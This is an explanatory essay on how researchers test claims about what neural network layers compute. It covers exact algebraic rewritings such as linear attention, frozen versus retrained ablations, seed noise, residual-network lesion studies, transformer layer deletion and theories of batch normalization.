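# Testing what a network's layers compute by exact rewriting and controlled ablation

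## What an account of a layer is, and the two ways to test it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error on a set of examples. Engineers build the function from layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another and passes it on. They know the formula of every layer because they wrote it, but it is much less clear what a layer contributes once training has fixed its weights. Researchers often describe that contribution in a short statement, for example that a layer stores facts, that it carries out a step of gradient descent on the incoming text, or that a deep stack of layers averages many shallow networks. An *account* is a statement of this kind about what a layer or block of layers computes and how.

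Many accounts of a layer start with algebra. A researcher rewrites the layer in a form that gives the same output for every input (an *equivalent reformulation*) and resembles something people already understand. Testing whether a trained network works the way the resemblance suggests requires a separate experiment. Researchers usually alter the layer in a way that should worsen the network's performance if the account is right, then measure that performance.

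### The parts of a transformer

The earliest cases come from image recognition, and the later ones mostly from the transformer, the design behind current language models. Text reaches a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the network as a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. After the last block, a matrix turns each vector into scores for the possible next tokens. Most designs also include normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size.

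A feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to each entry (often setting negative entries to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. An attention layer carries information from one token to another. It uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. For each token, it scores every token in view by taking the dot product of the first token's query with the scored token's key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to one. The token's output is the average of the values under those weights. An attention layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

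A residual connection around each layer adds the layer's result to its input, so that y = x + F(x), where F is the layer. A token's vector at any depth is therefore the sum of its original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. If an investigator deletes a layer, x still passes on unchanged. An investigator can also regroup the terms of the sum without changing its value.

Elhage and colleagues give a small example of such regrouping. The standard description of an attention layer stacks the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the same output as a sum, in which each head multiplies its result by its own block and adds its own contribution. The stacked form runs faster on hardware, but the sum makes it sensible to ask what a single head does. Elhage and colleagues also note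 that rotating the vectors passed between layers, along with every matrix that reads or writes them, would not change the model's behaviour. A change of weights that leaves the whole function the same is called a *reparameterisation*. Such changes are a reason not to read too much into the individual numbers inside a network.

### One computation, two descriptions

A simpler kind of attention shows how much of a layer an identity can explain. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas et al., 2020) proposed linear attention, which omits the softmax. The simplest version uses the raw dot products of the query and keys as weights. Suppose two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 3 and 5, and a later token has the query (2, 1). The dot products are 2 and 1, so the output is 2×3 + 1×5 = 11.

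A second procedure reaches the same number without comparing the query with any key. As each token arrives, multiply its key by its value and add the result to a running sum. The first token contributes 3×(1, 0) = (3, 0); the second contributes 5×(0, 1) = (0, 5); the sum is (3, 5). When the query comes, take its dot product with the sum: 2×3 + 1×5 = 11. In general, for a query q, keys k₁, k₂, … and values v₁, v₂, …,

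(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … = q·(k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + …),

because multiplication distributes over addition. When the values are vectors, the running sum becomes a matrix and the argument goes through unchanged.

One of the two descriptions looks like a search through stored items, and the other like a memory of fixed size that absorbs each item and discards the original. The number of comparisons in the search grows with the square of the text's length, while the computation for the running sum grows only in proportion to it. Katharopoulos and colleagues used this difference to generate very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than a standard transformer. But the outputs agree for every possible query, key and value, so the descriptions cannot be distinguished by their outputs on any input or benchmark. Whether the layer "really" searches or keeps a running sum is a question about which program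 the engineer chose to run.

Dividing the scores by their total, 3, gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and an output of 11/3. This is a different function, because doubling the query to (4, 2) doubles the unnormalised output to 22 but leaves the normalised one at 11/3. (Softmax, applied to the scores 2 and 1, would give about 3.54.) An experimenter can train one network with each rule and compare them.

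The second description still works with normalising, but it needs another running sum, of the keys alone, which here is (1, 1). The dot product of this sum with the query is 3, and dividing 11 by 3 gives 11/3 again. The layer that Katharopoulos and colleagues tested has this form, except that it first makes the entries of queries and keys positive. Ordinary softmax attention fits the pattern only if the vectors in the running sums have infinitely many entries, so nobody can run it exactly that way.

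### Three claims that sound alike

"This layer is a memory" may mean that the layer can be described as a memory, that its designers meant it to be one, or that a trained network uses it as one. Algebra settles the first claim, and the designers' paper usually settles the second. The third is a claim about mechanism. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) adopts the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. To establish the third claim, one has to describe the intermediate quantities in a particular network with specific weights.

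The running sum shows that the first claim can hold while the last fails. With keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query (1, 0) returns 3 and the query (0, 1) returns 5, so the layer stores two items that later tokens can fetch. Suppose training had instead given both tokens the key (1, 1). The running sum would be (8, 8), every query would return some multiple of 8, and no query could recover the 3 or the 5. The formula and the identity are the same in both cases, so whether "memory" is an apt word depends only on the weights.

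A trained network also may not work the way its designers intended. Mamba2 is a language-model architecture built around a state-space model, a recurrence that updates a fixed-size state token by token. It also contains a small convolution, which mixes each token with a few preceding ones. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained Mamba2 without that convolution, and its performance fell to the level of gated linear attention, a much simpler design that adds a fading factor to linear attention's running sum. The convolution contributed more than the state-space model for which the architecture is known. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that training may settle on a simpler function than a complicated module is able to compute.

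### From an identity to a prediction

An identity shows that a layer can be described in a particular way. To be worth testing, that description must also predict which change would reduce the network's performance, preferably a change that a rival account predicts would be harmless. If both accounts predict the same drop, the experiment can't distinguish between them.

Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, offer a compact example. Write X for the matrix of token vectors, and W_Q and W_K for the matrices that produce queries and keys. In a layer with one head, the scores are

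(X W_Q)(X W_K)ᵀ = X (W_Q W_Kᵀ) Xᵀ,

so they depend on the two matrices only through their product. One can therefore replace W_Q by the identity matrix, which does nothing, and W_K by W_K W_Qᵀ, and get exactly the same scores. For many heads and many layers the proof is harder. It requires a network without normalisation layers, and either residual connections around the attention layers only or the same weights in every layer.

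Practical transformers meet none of those conditions, so Karbevski and Mijoski trained small GPT-style models from scratch with no query matrix, on about 29.5 billion tokens. Once they adjusted the scaling of the attention scores, a reduced model with 117 million parameters matched the prediction error of the full 124-million-parameter baseline. Standard models cut down to the reduced size by other means did measurably worse, which rules out the explanation that the baseline had more parameters than it needed. The result supports the claim that a network of this size can do without a separate query matrix. They leave repeated runs with different random starts, larger models and downstream tasks for later work.

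The result is little evidence of whether an ordinary trained model uses its query matrix. Replacing that matrix with the identity in such a model, while leaving the key matrix unchanged, changes the scores. "Equivalent" here refers to the functions that the weights can express, and two ways of writing the same function may train differently. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, acts on the two matrices separately and not on their product, and Karbevski and Mijoski found that the reduced model benefits from higher learning rates.

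One account of attention holds that it works by averaging, so its weights have to sum to one. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several replacements for the softmax in models of 1.2 billion parameters, including two that break this rule. Sigmoid attention, which squashes each score separately, lowered average accuracy on twelve benchmarks by 16 percentage points. On its own, that result would support the averaging account. But Softpick, which subtracts 1/n from each of n softmax weights and sets negative results to zero, raised accuracy by 0.9 points, so summing to one cannot fully explain why attention works. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attention needs to be able to concentrate sharply on one token, as it can with Softpick, but this new account would have to be tested on another variant. They also did not tune the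 training settings for each variant, so part of the sigmoid model's drop in accuracy may come from settings that did not suit it.

### Retraining and freezing

The experiments so far are *retrained comparisons*, which train every variant from scratch. In a *frozen-checkpoint intervention*, researchers instead change one thing inside a trained network, keep every other weight fixed and measure again. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), which uses this second design, states that removing a component after training "is not equivalent to training an architecture without that component," so the same result can mean different things in the two designs.

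| Design | Performance holds | Performance drops |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained comparison | A network can reach this score without the component, so an account that makes it necessary fails for this task and size. Whether the original network used it stays open. | The component helps, or something that went with it does, such as extra parameters or easier training. Every account that predicted the drop survives. |
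| Frozen-checkpoint intervention | This network can spare the component on this measure. Either it made no use of it, or other layers cover the loss. | This network depends on the component, or the change gave later layers values unlike any they met in training. |

Retraining lets all the other weights adapt, which is both a strength and a weakness. If a retrained variant performs well, this shows that some network with that change can do the task, perhaps in a different way from the original. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) makes this point about image classifiers. To find out which pixels a classifier relies on, some researchers blank out pixels and retrain, so that images with missing parts are no longer unlike the network's training data. The retrained network is a surrogate, and conclusions about it may not hold for the original.

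Freezing keeps the original network under study but may push it into states that never arose in training. Most interventions must replace the missing component's output with something. Zero is a popular choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that it is arbitrary because there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for later layers. Other options include the component's average output or its output on an unrelated input.

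The damage measured in an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information that later layers needed, and it may also "spoof" those layers by inserting information that is false or conflicts with their other inputs. Only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant that does the least damage and used it as the replacement. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which the model must identify who received an object. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the average output, so most of the damage from these usual replacements on this task came from spoofing.

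The same problem affects finer interventions, which copy part of one internal state into another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this geometrically. If the states that occur naturally fill a disc of radius r around the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural states. But combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found such departures in three common intervention methods. Some are harmless because the difference does not affect what the next layers compute. Others activate pathways that no natural input uses, and these can even produce the behaviour the experimenter hoped to see.

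Freezing the weights does not prevent compensation either. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is removed from a language model, another layer partly compensates within the same pass through the network, even in models trained without randomly switching parts off. A frozen intervention can therefore exaggerate a component's role through spoofing or understate it through self-repair, and the size of the drop alone does not show which error is larger.

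The two designs can give very different results. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) studied networks that label each position in a sequence. Some contained a normalisation step that pools statistics along the whole sequence, which also carries information between distant positions. Removing a component from a finished network cut this shared path too, so the component's estimated effect included the loss from cutting it. These estimates differed from those made after retraining by roughly a factor of ten. The paper also cites an earlier finding by Hooker and colleagues that retraining after removing supposedly important input features overturned the ranking of the methods that had selected them.

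A careful study may use both designs, and the reader then has to track which result came from which. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) examined layers that adjust some of their own weights while processing a text, by gradient descent on the task of predicting each value from its key. These layers are commonly described as memories. Liu and colleagues reversed the direction of the adjustment, so that it made the predictions worse, and retrained from scratch. Performance stayed about the same, though the surrounding weights can compensate for the reversed sign. They also gave already trained models extra adjustment steps, which improved the predictions but lowered performance. This second test examines the actual trained model, but runs it with a number of steps it wasn't trained to use. Both results count against the simplest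 version of the memory account, but neither is conclusive.

### What makes a comparison fair

A *controlled ablation* tries to change only the component being tested, so that a drop in performance can be attributed to it, and to be sensitive enough that the absence of a drop is also informative. It keeps the data, number of parameters, computation and tuning effort equal, repeats the runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights and often the order of the data), and checks more than one model size.

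Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, showed why such care is necessary. They re-implemented more than 40 published modifications of the transformer in one codebase and compared them with a baseline of 223 million parameters. They trained every variant on the same data for the same number of steps, and used the same training settings for all but a few variants that needed a different optimiser. They tested each on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most modifications did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that helped tended to be minor changes, such as a different activation function, or to use more parameters or computation, or to come from the codebase used for the tests. To check for bugs, the team wrote to the inventors of twelve of the techniques. Six replied,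 and all six confirmed that the re-implementation was correct.

Narang and colleagues compared models of "equal size" by holding either the parameter count or the number of operations roughly constant, because some designs make it impossible to hold both. The Switch Transformer, which sends each token through only a fraction of its weights, had 1.1 billion parameters but needed about as many operations as the baseline. The Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly, had 84 million parameters and needed almost four times as many operations as the baseline. Researchers face the same choice on a smaller scale when an ablation removes a component and its parameters together, which is why the smaller standard models in Karbevski and Mijoski's experiment matter.

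Careful studies disagree on whether to tune each method separately. Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed, arguing that a useful improvement should not depend on them. As a check, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt, and the loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. Zhao and colleagues also used one recipe, arguing that separate tuning would bring back the confound they wanted to remove. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (2025), Allen-Zhu instead trained every model, including the baseline, at its own two or three best learning rates.

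Whether to keep the training recipe fixed or tune each variant separately depends on the question. An engineer who wants a drop-in improvement learns more from a fixed recipe. Separate tuning seems better for testing an account, because a drop in performance under settings chosen for the original layer may reflect a mismatched learning rate rather than the loss of what the component did. The variant and the baseline need equal tuning effort, or a well-tuned variant will beat a poorly tuned baseline.

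Scores also vary by chance. *Signal and Noise* (2025) distinguishes the variation caused by changing the random seed, the variation caused by reordering the training documents, and the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run. The last is by far the easiest to measure and can roughly stand in for the others. At the scale common in academic work, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Allen-Zhu found that the seed alone could shift accuracy by up to 4 percentage points on one standard benchmark and by 1 to 3 points on most of the rest. On tasks where the model writes out an answer, the shifts reached 9 points. Published gains at this scale are often around 2 points. Most of the differences between architectures in his comparison were not statistically significant, and the same must be true of many ablations that report "no loss" from a single run.

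Zhao and colleagues accounted for this noise when they compared 19 modifications with a baseline at 1.2 billion parameters. They used three seeds to estimate how much the baseline's score varies by luck, and treated gains below about half a point as noise. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62%, so they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Six modifications looked better than the baseline before the correction and two after it. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of those two, a rearrangement of the normalisation layers, broke down at about the same point with all three seeds. The seven promising variants that finished training at the larger size all stayed ahead of the baseline, but in a different order. Three seeds are few, and most variants had only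 one run, so the borderline cases remain uncertain.

The study also shows that the choice of measure can hide a failure. The sigmoid model scored 16 points below the baseline on the benchmarks, but its validation loss was only 2.4% higher. A researcher who looked only at validation loss might have reported that attention hardly needs its softmax.

Larger runs can reveal differences that noise hides in small ones. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens, partly to test whether transformers benefit from Canon layers. These are light connections that add to each token a weighted sum of itself and the three tokens before it. At academic scale, noise had mostly hidden the benefit. In the larger runs, which compared different learning rates, the worst model with Canon layers beat the best model without them in every setting. A single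 run at the largest size cost roughly $100,000, so he varied the learning rate but did not repeat seeds.

The same runs show how a missing control can lead to a wrong account. Gated DeltaNet extends gated linear attention with a "delta rule", which corrects what the running sum already holds before writing to it. In versions matched for parameters and state size, Gated DeltaNet did better at every model size. Once both had Canon layers, they came within 0.3 points of each other. Allen-Zhu concludes that the delta rule may mainly have supplied a way of mixing neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do directly and with less computation. The first comparison was fair by most standards, with equal data, parameters and tuning, but someone relying on it alone would have wrongly credited the correction for the lead.

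Networks that score equally well on a broad benchmark can still differ in what they do. In these runs, linear models matched or beat transformers on average across 13 standard tests. But every linear model scored below the transformers of its size when the task was to retrieve a birth year from a few short statements scattered among 500 unrelated tokens. An account of a layer as a retrieval device therefore needs a retrieval test, because the average score did not reveal this difference.

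## 2016 to 2018: residual networks and batch normalization

In 2015 residual connections made it possible to train image classifiers with more than a hundred layers. Most researchers credited the depth itself. They thought each layer builds more abstract features from the layer below: edges, then shapes, then whole objects. Two papers in 2016 disputed this and proposed different accounts of what the layers do. Both relied on the same experiment.

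### A network written as a collection of paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, begin with algebra. In these image networks a block is a short run of layers with one residual connection around it. Two blocks f₁ and f₂ turn an input x into

y₁ = x + f₁(x),

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)).

The last expression, drawn as a diagram, has four routes from input to output: around both blocks, through f₁ only, through f₂ only, or through f₁ and then f₂. Each additional block doubles the number of routes, so n blocks give 2ⁿ. Veit and colleagues propose that such a network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, usually by averaging.

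However, the formula for y₂ has only three terms for the four routes. Giving each route its own term would require splitting f₂(x + f₁(x)) into f₂(x) + f₂(f₁(x)), which is correct only if f₂ is linear. Suppose f₂ sets negative numbers to zero, x is 3 and f₁(x) is −2. Then f₂(3 − 2) is 1, but f₂(3) + f₂(−2) is 3. The network outputs 2, while the sum over four separate routes would be 4. The two routes through f₂ share a single evaluation of it, so its contribution depends on both at once. The diagram is an exact rewriting of the network, but this doesn't imply that the routes act separately. Veit and colleagues tested whether they do by experiment.

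For gradients the split is exact. By the chain rule, the derivative of y₂ with respect to x is

(1 + f₂′(y₁))(1 + f₁′(x)) = 1 + f₁′(x) + f₂′(y₁) + f₂′(y₁)f₁′(x),

with one term per route. Measuring how much gradient each path carries therefore rests on firmer ground than treating the output as a sum of paths.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They then deleted blocks from the trained network, keeping the residual connections and leaving all other weights unchanged. Researchers call such interventions lesions, a term from neuroscience. For comparison, Veit and colleagues also trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without residual connections.

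Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, behaved similarly. Deleting more blocks at once raised the error smoothly, from roughly 6% for an intact network to about 20% with ten blocks gone and much higher with twenty gone. Swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks of matching size also raised the error smoothly as the amount of shuffling increased.

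An ensemble degrades gradually as it loses members. Each deletion halves the number of paths in the residual network, whereas the VGG network has only one path to lose. But the number of paths alone doesn't explain performance. With twenty blocks deleted, the residual network performs badly even though 2³⁴ paths, about 17 billion, remain, so the explanation also requires some paths to matter far more than others.

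Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient flows through paths of different lengths in a residual network with 54 blocks. More than 95% of the paths cross between 19 and 35 blocks. They sampled paths of each length, let the gradient flow only through the chosen blocks, and recorded its size at the input. The size shrank roughly exponentially with path length. They multiplied it by the number of paths of each length and concluded that almost all of the gradient comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. This calculation adds up the gradients' sizes but ignores their directions, so it would miss any cancellation between paths.

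Deleting blocks also removes a smaller fraction of short paths than of long ones. Deleting d of n blocks leaves a fraction C(n−d, x)/C(n, x) of the paths of length x, where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. Deleting ten of 54 blocks therefore leaves 34% of the five-block paths, 10% of the ten-block paths, 1.5% of the 17-block paths and about 0.04% of the 27-block paths. This agrees with the lesion results in direction, but an explanation based on the paths of 5 to 17 blocks has to account for why losing most of them does so little harm.

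Finally, they retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks switched on for each batch of images, so that no path could be longer than 23 blocks and the typical path had 11 or 12. This network reached 5.96% error and the ordinary one 6.10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is good evidence that training doesn't need the long paths, but weaker evidence that the network acts as an ensemble, because any 23 active blocks still form a deep network in which each block feeds the next.

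### The same lesions under another account

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, pointed out that the ensemble account doesn't explain how a block can still work on a path that skips the block before it. If each block builds new features from the previous block's features, skipping a block gives the next one the wrong kind of input.

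A residual network for images consists of a few stages, and the size of the data changes only between stages. Greff and colleagues propose that all blocks in a stage work on the same features instead of each building new ones. The first block makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the later ones correct it. Deleting a correction makes the estimate slightly worse, but the next block can still use it. Swapping two corrections does limited harm for the same reason. In a VGG network, each layer replaces its input altogether, so deleting one ruins the network's performance. The refinement account thus predicts all the lesion results that Veit and colleagues had offered as evidence for an ensemble.

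It also predicts that what each block adds to a feature averages to zero over the data. If aₖ is the feature's value after block k and A is the value towards which the stage is converging, Greff and colleagues require the error to be zero on average, E[aₖ − A] = 0. Subtracting this equation for one block from the same equation for the next gives E[aₖ − aₖ₋₁] = 0. They checked the error on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Its mean was close to zero in the first three stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the estimates were too low on average.

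Three stages out of four is a fair result, but the test does little to distinguish the accounts, because contributions that average to zero are also consistent with the ensemble account. The blocks also contain batch normalization, which, as Greff and colleagues note, may keep the average near zero. A can't be observed, so the test needs a measurable substitute. If that substitute is the stage's final output, the spread will tend to shrink simply because fewer blocks remain to change the value.

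Their condition is also loose because it yields both the residual formula and the formula for highway networks, an earlier design in which a learned gate controls how much of the old value to keep. The two can perform very differently. In a small language model, highway layers reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 79.1, while residual layers reached 91.3, hardly better than the 92.6 of a plain layer. Greff and colleagues say it is hard to know in advance which design will suit a task.

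### Steps down the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more precise meaning. Let h be the vector entering a block, F(h) what the block adds, and L the loss, the error that training reduces. If the addition is small,

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h)·∂L/∂h.

Training should therefore favour additions whose dot product with the gradient is negative, which move the vector in a direction that lowers the loss. They measured the cosine of the angle between each block's addition and the gradient in four network designs on CIFAR-10, where −1 would mean an exact step of gradient descent. The cosine was negative for every block and more negative for later ones. In the last block of a 110-layer network, it was about −0.1.

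Any block whose small addition improves the prediction must have a negative dot product, within the accuracy of the approximation, even if it lies on one of many independent paths. The differences between blocks are therefore more informative than the sign. Two of the four designs lacked the extra convolutions that usually link one stage to the next. In those two, the first block's addition was up to twice the size of its input, and deleting the first few blocks was catastrophic, while deleting most of the later ones had little effect. In the two designs with the extra convolutions, no deletion did as much damage. These results show that not all residual blocks tolerate deletion, and the older view that layers build new features still seems right for some of the early ones.

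If later blocks refine one estimate, it should be possible to repeat a single block. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained 110-layer network for 20 extra steps. The values exploded until the researchers scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on about 51 test images near the decision boundary rose from 43% to 53%, although the loss on the whole test set got worse.

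They also trained networks in which the later blocks of each stage shared one set of weights. At first, the shared network did worse on validation images than a 38-layer network with about as many parameters. Giving each repetition its own batch normalization parameters and statistics fixed this. Test error was then 6.62%, against 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for an ordinary 110-layer network with three times the parameters. On CIFAR-100, a similar task with a hundred classes, the shared network was slightly worse than the 38-layer one. One repeated operation can apparently do much of what the later blocks do, but not all of it.

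| Experiment | Ensemble of paths | Refinement of one estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one block | Little harm, because half the paths remain | Little harm, because the estimate is only slightly worse | Little harm, except for the first blocks in some designs |
| Shuffle blocks of the same size | Gradual harm | Gradual harm | Gradual harm |
| Average what a block adds | No prediction | Zero | Near-zero mean error in three of four stages |
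| Repeat the last block | No clear prediction | Further improvement | Gains on borderline images, after scaling |
| Share weights among later blocks | No clear prediction | Little harm | Harm at first, mostly repaired by separate normalization |

The lesions in the first two rows support both accounts equally. Both accounts may be partly true, as Jastrzębski and colleagues allow, because a network can refine an estimate through contributions that depend only weakly on one another.

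### Lesions in language models

Researchers have repeated these lesions on transformers, which also have residual connections. *Transformer Layers as Painters* reports that frozen language models tolerate skipped, reordered or parallel layers fairly well on some kinds of problem. Emergence AI's *Exploring the Functional Roles of Transformer Layers* adds that replacing the weights of the middle layers with those of a single middle layer does more damage than skipping them, so layers that a model can spare are not necessarily copies of each other. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* uses a gentler lesion, which keeps the layer but resets its weights to their values before training. This hurts performance for some layers but not for others.

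*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the choice of lesion. "Replacement" copies one layer's weights over another's, so that one layer runs twice and the other not at all. "Interchange" swaps the order of two layers. Garcia measured how much each change shifted a model's next-token predictions, then used the scores to choose layers and deleted them without retraining.

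In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, deleting three layers chosen by interchange raised perplexity by 10.2%, while deleting three chosen by replacement raised it by 48.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B the increases were nearly equal, at 40.3% and 39.1%, although the deleted layers were 24 to 26 for interchange and 9 to 11 for replacement.

Garcia's controls complicate both results. The 10.2% degradation came from deleting layers within a middle cluster; choosing more widely spaced layers by the same score caused 15.3%. Deleting three random layers in Qwen caused 17.2%, far less than deleting the set chosen by replacement. In Llama, three random deletions caused 40.4%, and neither test did noticeably better. With five deletions, both did better than random selection, with degradation of about 85% compared with 142%. Which score predicts better also depends on the task. In a separate run on Qwen, replacement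 scores tracked the effect of deleting a single layer more closely than interchange scores did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62.

These tests bear on the two accounts from 2016. If the middle layers repeated one refining operation, replacing one with another should do little harm. Among 102 pairs of nearby layers in Qwen, none met Garcia's threshold for similarity under replacement, while 18 did under interchange. The layers seem to do different things, but their order often matters little. The gap between the tests also grows during training. In Pythia-410M, a smaller model with published intermediate checkpoints, it rose from 0.035 before training to 0.263 at the end, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

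The ensemble account needs layers to make separate contributions to a sum, but layers can be interchangeable without doing so. For example, if two identical layers each add a copy of their input, swapping them changes nothing, yet together they turn x into 4x, whereas separate contributions would give 3x. Garcia makes a similar inference from interchangeability to separate contributions to explain why interchange should identify removable layers, but relies on the deletion results and not on a proof.

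The same paper also tests merging two layers by averaging their weights, and the result differs again. In GPT-2 Medium, layers 4 and 5 are the most similar pair under replacement, and deleting layer 5 raises perplexity by only 5.1%, but merging the two raises it by 677%.

The result of an ablation depends on how the damage is measured as well as on what is removed. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) deleted seven or nine layers from three models of about 8 billion parameters, using seven search methods. They chose layers either to keep perplexity low on web text or to preserve the model's preference for correct answers on commonsense questions. Selecting for perplexity mostly removed runs of neighbouring layers in the middle and later part of the network, while selecting for correct answers removed more scattered layers.

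After nine layers chosen by the simplest search method were removed from Qwen3-8B, average perplexity on three texts was 32 under the perplexity criterion and 54,071 under the question criterion. Accuracy on six reasoning tests was almost the same under both, at 54.7% and 53.3%, down from 74.1% for the intact model. A layer that isn't needed for answering multiple-choice questions can therefore still be needed for predicting text. Kim and colleagues used one random seed and changed the criterion and the data together, so they can't tell which of the two produced the different selections. Changing the search method moved reasoning accuracy by up to 7.5 points, while changing the criterion moved it by up to 5.8.

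### Batch normalization and shifting inputs

Batch normalization, which complicated the test of the refinement account, became the subject of a similar dispute. It acts on each unit, meaning one number in a layer's output, across a batch of training examples. If h is the unit's value for one example, and μ and σ² are its mean and variance over the batch, the layer computes

BN(h) = β + γ(h − μ)/√(σ² + ε).

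*Recurrent Batch Normalization* (2016) gives the formula in essentially this form. Training adjusts γ and β, and ε is a small constant. Suppose a unit's values for three examples are 2, 4 and 6. Before γ and β apply, the normalised values are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The values 12, 14 and 16 give the same result, so a change in earlier layers that adds 10 to the unit's value for every example does not affect later layers.

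Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, observed that each training update to the early layers changes the distribution of values that later layers receive. They called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that normalization speeds up training by reducing it. Their network with batch normalization matched the best ImageNet classifier of the time in 7% of the training steps. This is strong evidence that the method speeds up training, but it doesn't show that reducing internal covariate shift is the reason.

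Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, built a variant that should fail if the account is right. They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, with it, and with random noise applied after it. At every training step, the noise gave each unit a new shift between −0.5 and 0.5 and a new scale between 1 and 1.25, and varied both slightly from example to example. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in the network without batch normalization.

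Without noise, final test accuracy was 83% with batch normalization and 80% for the plain network. With added noise, the network with batch normalization still trained almost as well as it did without noise, and much better than the noiseless plain network. The plain network did not train at all with the same noise. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that batch normalization works by keeping layer inputs stable.

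The experiment refutes the claim that inputs must be stable at every layer, but it doesn't exclude a weaker version of the 2015 account, in which normalization helps by stopping shifts from accumulating. A shift common to the whole batch passes through the next layer's weights as another common shift, which the next normalization subtracts. The noise therefore disturbs each layer of the normalized network but has little chance to build up over many layers. In the plain network it can build up, and that network's failure under noise fits the weaker claim.

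*Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) objects that Ioffe and Szegedy's idea is too vaguely defined to be easily falsified. Santurkar and colleagues tried a second definition, based on gradients. They computed the gradient for one layer's weights, updated all the layers before it, and computed the gradient again. A larger difference between the two gradients means that the earlier updates changed the layer's task more. The difference was often larger in networks with batch normalization than in networks without it. The contrast was sharpest in a 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions, where the two gradients barely differed in the plain version but were nearly uncorrelated in the normalized one.

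### The smoothness account and its critics

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother as a function of the weights. On a smooth loss the gradient changes slowly, so it remains reliable over a longer step and training can use a higher learning rate. They measured this by moving from the current weights in the direction of the gradient and recording how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, batch normalization reduced the change in the gradient by a factor of nearly a hundred.

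They supported the measurements with a theorem that compares two networks with identical weights, one of which has a batch normalization layer added. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's values over a batch of m examples in the plain network, ĝ the same gradient in the normalised network, ŷ the unit's normalised values, and **1** a vector of ones. Then

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²)[‖g‖² − (**1**·g)²/m − (g·ŷ)²/m].

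The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would only shift or rescale the unit's values across the batch, and normalization cancels both kinds of change. The factor in front increases the bound if σ is smaller than γ, but Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice.

They also note that for any given weights and data, some choice of γ and β restores the original values exactly. The two networks then produce the same outputs on that batch but have different gradients, so the benefit must come from training and not from what the layer can compute.

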